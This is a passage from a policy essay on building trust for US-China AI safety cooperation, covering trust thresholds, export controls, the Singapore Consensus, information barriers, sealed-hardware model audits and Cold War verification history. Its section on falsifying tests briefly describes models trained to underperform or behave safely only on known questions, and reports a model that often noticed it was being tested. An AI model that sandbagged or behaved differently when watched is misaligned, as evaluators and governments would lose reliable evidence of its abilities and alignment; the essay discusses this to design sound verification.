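MacCarthy and Schonander reject reciprocity as the basis for the talks and endorse Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which neither side adopts a test or a safeguard only because the other does. This is good advice about safeguards, which a country should want for its own sake, but it is less helpful about access. A government that grants the next level of access regardless of what happened at the previous one gives up its main way of responding to cheating.

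### How much trust is enough

Suppose a government must choose whether to share or hold back, and its rival will either keep its word or cheat. Each of the four combinations has a payoff for the government.

| | Rival keeps faith | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares | R | S |
| Government holds back | T | P |

R is the value to a state of an exchange in which both sides keep their word. T is the value of taking what the rival offers and giving nothing back, S is the value of being exploited this way, and P is the value of no exchange. A state is trustworthy if it prefers R to T, as players do in Jervis's Stag Hunt, and untrustworthy if it prefers T to R, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

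Let p be the probability that the rival keeps faith. On average, sharing is worth pR + (1 − p)S and holding back is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Sharing is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. The government loses P − S by sharing with a partner that cheats, and gains R − T by sharing with an honest partner instead of exploiting it. With R = 3, T = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, the loss and the gain are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If S is −9, perhaps because the shared material would help someone build a weapon, the threshold is 0.9.

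These numbers are invented, and no government could measure its own precisely. But the formula shows that sharing more sensitive material requires more trust only when the possible loss grows faster than the gain. If a higher level of exchange lowered S to −9 but also raised R to 11, the loss and the gain would both be 9 and the threshold would return to 0.5. In biology, the possible loss probably does grow faster, since sending the test questions would add much more to it than to the benefit.

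Estimating p is also harder than it looks, because even a trustworthy rival may hold back out of fear. Suppose American officials think there is an 80 percent chance that China is trustworthy, and a 60 percent chance that a trustworthy China would trust the United States enough to share. Then p is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below even the lower threshold of 0.5. The officials could raise the 60 percent figure by making the United States easier to trust.

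The same difficulty affects the broader argument in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. The paper may be right about the payoffs, but each government also has to believe that the other sees them the same way and will act on them.

### What kept promises prove

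A government can revise its estimate as it watches what the rival does. Suppose it starts at p = 0.5, and ignore for now the chance that an honest partner holds back from fear. A trustworthy partner always keeps its promises, and an untrustworthy one keeps each small promise with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the partner is trustworthy after n kept promises as

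0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ).

After five kept promises this is about 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.9. After four it is just below. The result depends heavily on how an untrustworthy partner behaves when little is at stake.

| Chance that an untrustworthy partner keeps a small promise | After 1 kept promise | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
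| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If an untrustworthy partner always keeps small promises, the government learns nothing from any number of them. This is realistic because a rival that wants something from a higher level has good reason to keep every promise at the lower ones. A rival that breaks promises undetected has the same clean record. Even if an untrustworthy partner breaks one small promise in ten, it takes 21 kept promises to raise the estimate to 0.9.

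A government should ask how tempting each promise was to break before it counts how many the rival has kept. Attending meetings proves very little. Reporting an embarrassing failure on time proves more, as does admitting testers at short notice when the rival had something to lose by doing so. A good record on public documents and shared terms is a reason to try exchanging test methods, but a poor reason to open a data centre, because the rival has not yet faced a temptation of that size.

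In the simplest version of the example, a trustworthy partner never breaks a promise, so one broken promise proves that the partner is untrustworthy. Real governments miss deadlines and lose track of what their agencies are doing. Suppose a trustworthy partner keeps 95 percent of its promises and an untrustworthy one keeps 60 percent. Five kept promises then raise the estimated probability that the partner is trustworthy from 0.5 to about 0.91, and a single broken one lowers it to about 0.55. That is still high enough for the exchange with a threshold of 0.5, but not for the one with a threshold of 0.9. Access should therefore fall faster than it rises, though one failure need not end the exchange.

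Earning access takes time. If delegations met twice a year and tested one promise at each meeting, testing five promises would take two and a half years. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus, but warns that focusing only on what they can agree on today could lock them into rules that become obsolete as the technology changes. If officials define a level of access around a particular model or test, that level may be outdated by the time the rival has earned it. The partners can reduce this problem by defining levels according to what the shared material would let someone do, and by reviewing them whenever much stronger models appear.

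### Ranking countries without building trust

Governments already grade access to AI, mostly according to which countries they regard as friends. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and some EU members such as Poland, had a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with some exceptions. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

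A government in the middle group could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security, and companies that met American security standards could obtain more chips. China had no such options. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said, among other reasons, that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

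In June 2026 American officials again graded access by nationality, this time to the models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government used export-control law to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. According to Asia Society, officials feared that foreign adversaries and non-state groups would get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing its models from American users as well. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, dates the models' return to 1 July. In mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

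These measures ranked access without building trust, because a rival could not change its rank by behaving well. China's group in the 2025 rule followed from an arms embargo, so it did not depend on how careful Chinese laboratories were. The 2026 order responded to a possible weakness in an American product, and nobody in Beijing or London could have learned from it how to qualify for access next time. The United States did not ask the rival to keep any promise, so it had no evidence with which to revise p in the example above.

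The restrictions can still make sense, because a government can keep chips or models away from a rival without learning anything about the rival's character. But Asia Society suggests that the June order may have encouraged other countries to look at Chinese open-source models, which American officials cannot switch off. Restrictions also tend to bring restrictions in return. After China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the Chinese company Alibaba banned the model internally. Each side is reducing the other's access without telling it what would restore that access. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that such exchanges could keep escalating and undermine the AI dialogue that both governments had agreed to restart.

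### Preparing before trust exists

A government can prepare for cooperation even if it does not yet trust its rival. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a May 2026 RAND paper, which starts from the premise that keeping open the option of working with China serves American interests. The paper proposes five lines of effort, or strands of work that can go on side by side, so China would not have to complete one to reach the next. Such planning is attractive because much of it needs no partner. A government can train specialists and work out secure ways to run a test before it knows whether it will ever use them. Although this preparation reveals nothing about the rival's intentions, it allows the government to act quickly if an accident suddenly makes cooperation urgent.

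Other proposals do have stages, but they differ over when to include the rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) brings China in at the second of four stages. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials would open secure lines to each other and exchange information, partly so that neither country mistook rapid progress in AI for a sign of imminent aggression. The two countries would later test verification systems together and, in the final stage, turn this cooperation into a formal international agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves agreements with adversaries until its fifth phase. By then, a US-led partnership of allies would be building the most advanced models, and chip restrictions would be keeping China from competing. Starting later protects the partnership's lead, but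 China seems less likely to believe American assurances after being shut out of the earlier phases.

Supporters of the later start would reply that an agreement can rest on verification. They cite the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear forces intensively despite having little trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also holds that verification allows meaningful coordination between countries that deeply distrust each other. One of its aims is to confirm that a model evaluation is authentic, which would make shared results much more valuable. *The Closing Window*, however, argues that major powers need a minimum of trust even to agree on a verification regime. This seems right, because a state has to admit inspectors or install hardware before either can verify anything. Verification can replace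 much of the trust required at the top of the ladder, but the two sides still have to climb high enough to set it up.

Safeguards can also make an exchange acceptable without changing anyone's opinion of the rival, by limiting what it could take if it cheated. If they raised S from −9 to −3 in the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, and three kept promises would be enough instead of five. Adding safeguards may well be quicker than waiting for the rival to prove itself, provided the safeguards withstand specialists trying to defeat them.

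## Placing intermediaries and barriers between rivals

Buffers between rivals give both sides someone or something new to trust. Scientists from two hostile countries can meet in a third, or contribute to an international report whose writers answer to neither government. Engineers can build a machine that examines a secret object and reveals only what both sides have agreed to share. Armed forces can stay a set distance apart.

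| Buffer | What it blocks | What still passes | Whom both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-country host | Either rival's control of the venue and guest list | Whatever the guests tell each other | The host, and any government able to put pressure on it |
| International expert body | Either rival's veto over the text | Published evidence and the nominees' comments | The chair and the writers |
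| Technical barrier | Raw measurements, models and test questions | An agreed result | Whoever designed and built the equipment |
| Physical separation | Collisions and surprise at close range | Long-range weapons and anything sent over a network | Whoever watches the line |

### Singapore and the text its guests agreed

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to decide what AI safety researchers should study. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all attending in a personal capacity. A committee of eight, two of them from Tsinghua, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the participants revised over several rounds (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Singapore, the host, also had a part in the writing, as two of the five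 writing coordinators worked for one of its government agencies.

The text covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. It leaves out AI policy, which probably made agreement much easier. Song and colleagues compare their chosen subjects to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information even though they compete for customers.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. Its contributors include people from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and of a Chinese government think tank, but nobody from CAISI,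 the American institute. The list of contributors shows that scientists and companies on both sides accept Singapore as a host, but it is weaker evidence that both governments would.

Both documents record agreement on which problems deserve research. The participants did not test a model together or exchange unpublished results, so in Bucknall and colleagues' terms this is coordination rather than collaboration. For example, the 2026 text calls for hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information. Negotiators can now point out that scientists from both countries want such hardware, but the text commits nobody to building it.

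### Expert bodies with nominees from both sides

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated an adviser to the first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif M. Khan, a Commerce Department official. The independent writers had full discretion over the content. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, states that the advisers gave technical feedback only. Governments could therefore comment through their advisers but could not veto the text.

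Governments cannot veto the report, but they can withdraw their support. The second edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States. According to Bengio, American officials commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, still reviewed it, so the report lost official support more than expertise. The loss of official support matters because the report is meant to give governments a common account of the evidence. China has stayed involved, although part of the secretariat comes from the AI Security Institute of the British government, an American ally.

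The United States also opposed a similar body at the UN. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, as Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports. It raised these objections before the panel had produced any findings. Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The members serve in a personal capacity, but that does little to reassure a government that doubts whether a rival's nominee can act independently.

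### How an information barrier works

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, some of it still in warhead parts. Inspectors needed to know that a closed container held weapons plutonium, but a normal measurement would have revealed secrets about the weapon's design. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could not detect anything secret. They found none, so they decided to use a sensitive instrument and put a barrier around it.

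*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), a joint paper by American, Russian and IAEA specialists, describes a machine with a barrier that would, roughly, let out the answers to three questions: whether a container holds plutonium, whether it holds at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as American and Russian weapons do, and whether it holds more plutonium than an agreed minimum.

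1. The operators check the instruments against radioactive sources that are not secret.
2. The host places the closed container in a shielded chamber, where the inspectors cannot see it.
3. One detector measures gamma rays, which reveal the type of plutonium. Another counts neutrons, which together with the gamma rays give its mass.
4. Simple computers inside the shielding compare the measurements with the agreed limits. They have no hard drives and keep secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
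5. A one-way connection carries the three answers out, and a green light means yes and a red light no.
6. If anyone opens the machine during a secret measurement, a separate security device cuts the power and the data disappear.

This design protects the host's secrets, but the inspectors also need a reason to trust the lights. The machine therefore had an open mode, in which inspectors could watch the raw data while it measured non-secret material. The measuring instruments received no signal showing which mode was on, so inspectors could expect them to work the same way in both. Still, three green lights would not have proved that a container held part of a warhead. The parties had decided not to seek such proof because it would have put more secrets at risk.

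Secrecy also made the machine hard to repair. American engineers built two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000, and both developed occasional faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. The engineers spent a long time looking for the cause because the barrier hid it from them too. Langner and colleagues suggest showing the error codes only to the host, through a connection that would assure inspectors the host was not tampering with the machine.

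### Why nobody used it

The main obstacle was political. By November 2001, Shea writes, Russia and the United States were very close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. But the new administrations of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested, and a separate agreement on surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the two governments declared the project a success, closed it and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, says those negotiations never took place.

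The accounts differ on how much technical work was left. Shea quotes the working group's conclusion that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, also mainly blames politics, but lists three unsettled questions: what the scheme would cost, when the IAEA could stop monitoring material, and how each party could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment. If the IAEA supplied a machine, for example, Russia might examine it by secret methods, reject it without giving a reason and never return it. The parties agreed to design, build and test the machine together, but the initiative ended before they could.

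American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA, and as late as 2010 they demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials. Mayhew is probably right that the parties could have settled the remaining questions with more time. The project is a good precedent for designing a barrier together, but it offers little evidence that governments would trust one, because none ever had to rely on the machine's results in a real inspection.

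Tampering is still a hard problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a digital barrier may contain millions of components too small to check with X-ray imaging. The team instead built an analog barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, only 15 of which handle the sensitive signal. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, but the team leaves open how to guard against someone swapping a part during manufacture or shipping. AI testers cannot copy this solution, because a large model needs modern chips, which are even harder to inspect than those digital barriers.

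### The same idea applied to AI models

Two rival states may each want to know whether the other's best model exceeds an agreed level of skill at finding software flaws, without handing over their own model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a system that provides most of what they would need, though it was built for companies and auditors. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

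1. The two states agree on the testing software, the threshold and the form of the answer.
2. State A starts a sealed machine. Its chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, and both states compare this with the agreed version.
3. State A's developer encrypts the model and loads it. State B's testers encrypt their questions and load them. Neither can read what the other put in.
4. The machine runs the test and compares the score with the threshold.
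5. It releases the word "above" or "below", with a signed record that ties the answer to digital fingerprints of the model and the test.
6. The machine clears its memory, and the states repeat the test on State B's model.

State B has good reason to keep its questions secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly, or to behave safely, only on those questions.

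The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1 at about 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the normal cost, which a government could easily afford.

The scores also varied. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the sealed environment and 52.6 and 48.6 percent in two ordinary set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model chooses words. The same model would have been above a 50 percent threshold twice and below it once. The two states would need to average several runs and decide in advance how to treat a score close to the threshold.

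Even yes-or-no answers reveal a lot if a rival can ask often enough. If State B could choose a new threshold for each test, each answer would halve the range of possible scores. After ten answers, State B would know a score out of 100 to within about a tenth of a point (100/2¹⁰), apart from random variation. The states should therefore fix both the threshold and the number of tests before testing starts.

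### What a state could still falsify

| Way to cheat | What the sealed test shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a weaker model | The fingerprint of the model the machine tested | Whether the state has a stronger one |
| Train the model to hide its ability | Its score on questions the developer has not seen | How it would do with better prompts or more training |
| Rig the testing software | The exact version that ran | Flaws that neither side noticed in that version |
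| Rig the chip | Nothing reliable, because the chip signs the record | Whether the answer is genuine |

Submitting a weaker model is the easiest of these, and here the comparison with plutonium fails. A state could also choose which containers to show the IAEA, but plutonium in a monitored store cannot be in a weapon at the same time. A model is a file its owner can copy, so testing one model does not restrict what the state does with any other. The fingerprint is most useful for a model already in public use, because outsiders can then check that the state tested the same one.

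Models may also behave differently during a test, even if nobody trained them to. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 Singapore text that the evaluation company Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model and found that it mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Plutonium, by contrast, gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes the related point that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

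Most of the chips that Schnabl and colleagues name come from American companies, so Beijing would have to trust American hardware with its best model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced state. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. That would make it harder to pass off a false result, but the model and the questions would be on several machines, and a break-in at any one would expose both.

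Both states could solve some of these problems by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, as a common test object. They could compare fingerprints to confirm that they had the same file, and neither would have a secret in it to protect. If their scores differed, each could repeat the other's test and look for the cause. They could also run the model in both the sealed machine and an ordinary computer, and treat any large difference in results as a sign of a fault or tampering. The plutonium machine's open mode served the same purpose.

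Testing an open-weight model first is worthwhile because it checks the method with little effort, and two states that cannot agree on a public model's score should not go on to compare secret ones. Such a rehearsal would not reveal a chip rigged to falsify results for one particular model. It also would not show what either state's best models can do, since open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, according to estimates in the 2026 Singapore text.

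### Keeping armed forces apart

There is no settled model of a buffer zone for AI-enabled or autonomous forces. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that many international conversations about AI, peace and security in 2025 were still exploratory. The closest working example is the 2018 military agreement between North and South Korea. It applied to drones in general, banning them within 15 kilometres of the border in the east and 10 kilometres in the west.

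Such a rule mainly gives the two sides more time to react. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to cross 10 kilometres, which is enough time for an officer to make a telephone call but hardly enough to investigate. Faster weapons would need wider zones, and distance does not protect against an attack on a computer network. A zone for autonomous forces would also need a rule for malfunctions, because an observer can see that a machine has crossed the line but not whether a commander sent it.

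Distance also makes it harder to watch the other side. In November 2023, after North Korea launched a spy satellite, South Korea suspended the no-fly zones so that it could resume surveillance near the border. A buffer that prevents accidents but limits surveillance may not last through a crisis, when each army most wants to know what the other is doing.

### Pressure, law and missing audiences

A rival can put pressure on a host country through the host's own interests. Singapore was not among the 18 close partners in the American chip rule of January 2025, so its supply of advanced chips would have depended partly on Washington's goodwill. A host in that position might invite fewer Chinese engineers without being asked. This has not obviously happened, since Huawei and Alibaba employees contributed to the 2026 text, but Washington has little reason to object to a meeting that produces a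 list of research priorities. Pressure would be more likely if Singapore offered to house the sealed machines.

The law may also stop an exchange that scientists on both sides want. Bucknall and colleagues note that American export controls cover encryption software, and a sealed test depends on encryption. An American laboratory might therefore need a licence to send its testing system to a Chinese partner. Wagner and Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argue that American researchers lack clear rules for working with China. They propose sorting scientific fields and subfields into green, yellow and red according to security risk. This would help universities that now have to guess which work is allowed, provided the categories are much narrower than "AI evaluation".

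Even a well-protected exchange achieves little if its results do not reach government. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that the Americans who meet Chinese researchers and those who advise Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate groups. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners doubt their independence. The essay appeared before official talks began in September 2026, and those talks could give the researchers better access to decision-makers.

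By contrast, the Trilateral Initiative's specialists worked for their governments from the start, but the governments lost interest before the work was complete. Mayhew argues that nobody pays for the technical work unless an agreement is in view, so there is no tested system to include by the time an agreement becomes possible.

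## Unofficial and scientific dialogues and what they achieved

People in Track 2 talks, unlike the specialists who designed the plutonium machine, do not act for their governments, so they can change policy only indirectly. For that to happen, an expert has to learn something from the other side and take it to officials at home, and the idea then has to reach a negotiation and change the result. To show that talks had this effect, a researcher needs evidence for each step and has to rule out other explanations.

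| Step | Evidence that it happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts learn something or change their minds | Written views from before and after the meetings | They read the same argument elsewhere |
| They brief officials | Dated memos, or officials who remember the conversation | The officials already knew |
| The idea reaches a negotiation | A matching proposal that appears after the briefing | The other government's diplomats supplied it |
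| The idea alters the result | Records of leaders who were undecided until they heard it | Leaders wanted the agreement for other reasons |

### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the best-known case. They began in 1957 with funding from the businessman Cyrus Eaton, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. Their admirers credit them with helping bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each superpower to two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles.

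The argument for the treaty came from the United States. If one side builds a missile defence, the other's cheapest response is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it, which speeds up the arms race. In a crisis, defences also favour whoever strikes first, because the defences then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this thinking to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with a shared theory of how something works. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended heavily on experts' theories and models. American scientists put the case to Soviet scientists in 1964 and proposed a treaty, according to von Hippel (1989) in *Arms Control Physics*.

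The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists then carried the idea to their leaders. Rani checks his case step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The evidence is strongest for the first step. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after this change credited it to the informal meetings in between. He could have read the argument in American journals, but they presented it in terms of American interests, and he had less reason to trust the writers.

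There is much less evidence that the scientists briefed Soviet leaders. They had connections to Brezhnev, the prime minister and the arms control commission, but almost no record survives of them appealing to the leaders directly. The leadership did pay attention to Pugwash. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leadership heard about the disagreement. One regular participant was a KGB agent, who could have reported to the leaders himself.

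It is even harder to tell whether the scientists changed the result. Soviet officials came to use the American argument, but perhaps only because it made negotiating easier. Brezhnev also wanted an arms control success, and if his technical advisers had already decided that missile defence would not work, he gave up little by agreeing to limit it. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the advisers had all given up on missile defence, in which case the leaders would have signed anyway, and that some were still optimistic, in which case the scientists' advice was crucial.

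Rani nevertheless counts the treaty as a big win for Track 2 diplomacy, which seems generous when the odds are even. The treaty is also the most promising case supporters could have picked, so it is weak evidence about ordinary dialogues. Evangelista has since written, in a review forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF, that newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he could, so that estimate may change. For now, Pugwash is good evidence that scientists can persuade a rival's scientists, but only suggestive evidence that this changes treaties.

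### Earthquake stations beside a nuclear test site

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists took on a narrower question that they could answer with instruments. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not ratified it, and the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

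The accusation depended on how seismologists estimate yield, the energy an explosion releases. They average the magnitude M that distant stations record and convert it to the yield q with a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + correction,

where A and B come from past explosions of known size. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet test sites does not. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada unless the correction allows for the difference. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300.

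*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that an American review panel accepted in 1977 that the estimated yields of Soviet tests needed a correction, but chose one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but within the scatter expected from random error.

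On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a halt in testing. The Los Angeles Times called the Soviet permission unprecedented. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests, so at first the stations had no Soviet tests to measure. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site to check how sensitive the instruments were.

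The American government was slow to take up the idea. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, even as it complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. But once the NRDC project had shown that Moscow would allow such stations, a consortium of American universities negotiated for more. In April 1988 it joined the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy in a Joint Seismic Program, which planned about 20 stations. Within two years, a private experiment had become a programme that included a government agency. Van der Vink worked for the university consortium and Paine for NRDC, so both had reason to judge the project favourably, but the agreements they describe are on record.

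### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred another way to measure yield, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic estimates.

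The comparison flattered CORRTEX. Its margin assumed rock like that at American test sites and precise knowledge of where the bomb and cable lay. At a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between them could shift the estimate for a test near the limit by some 50 kilotons. The seismic figure, on the other hand, assumed that analysts used one type of wave. If they combine Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

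F = e^(ln K / √Z),

so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union and a few explosions of known yield would have narrowed it further. In 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be no significant improvement on well-calibrated seismic measurement.

The two governments decided to try the methods on real explosions. Specialists from their weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and in May 1988 the foreign ministers signed an agreement for one test in each country, with both sides measuring the yield on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to the *Washington Post*, and Soviet instruments far from the site gave 140. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the Americans' preferred method had put their own test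 over the limit. But with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton explosion could produce a reading from about 108 to 182 kilotons, so both results were consistent with a legal test.

The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The White House said that day, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown that CORRTEX worked and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The American government did not publish the yield of the Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine say that Moscow had given permission to publish it, but the American ambassador to the talks denied that the two sides ever agreed to its release. In September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules.

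Accounts differ on whether the scientists or the governments deserve the credit. *Советско-американский проект*, Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the seismic stations, claims that the scientists' demonstration got the stalled negotiations moving and achieved what politicians could not. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says that the weapons specialists came together at both governments' request, after Mikhail Gorbachev's rise had improved relations. The stations may have made foreign instruments at a test site easier to imagine. But the governments wrote the experiment's rules and chose its staff, and the Americans used it to promote a rival method. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for joint technical work under official orders, but weaker evidence for unofficial dialogue.

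It also served a purpose that NRDC's scientists opposed, which was to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test or help verify a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on such methods would delay a ban. Governments can evidently use technical cooperation to postpone a harder decision as well as to prepare for it.

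### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

Russian and American participants agree that cooperation between their nuclear laboratories began with the 1988 experiment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said its main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. In 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, the laboratories' directors visited one another. From 1994, American laboratories helped Russian ones guard and account for their plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

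In this case, personal trust led to practical work that dealt with a real danger. But Russia was short of money, the United States paid for much of the equipment, and neither government then regarded the other as its main rival. Those circumstances were unusual, and the United States and China are in a very different position today.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a smaller exchange in the mid-1990s, on verifying arms control and protecting nuclear material. It ended amid allegations of Chinese spying at American laboratories. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on American warheads. Once the accusation was public, few officials could defend hosting Chinese weapons scientists, whether or not the exchange had leaked anything. The two sides had not agreed how to investigate such a charge or suspend only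 the work it concerned. A similar accusation could end an AI exchange just as easily, because its participants would also be experts in the technology each government most wants to protect.

### Talking to the Enemy

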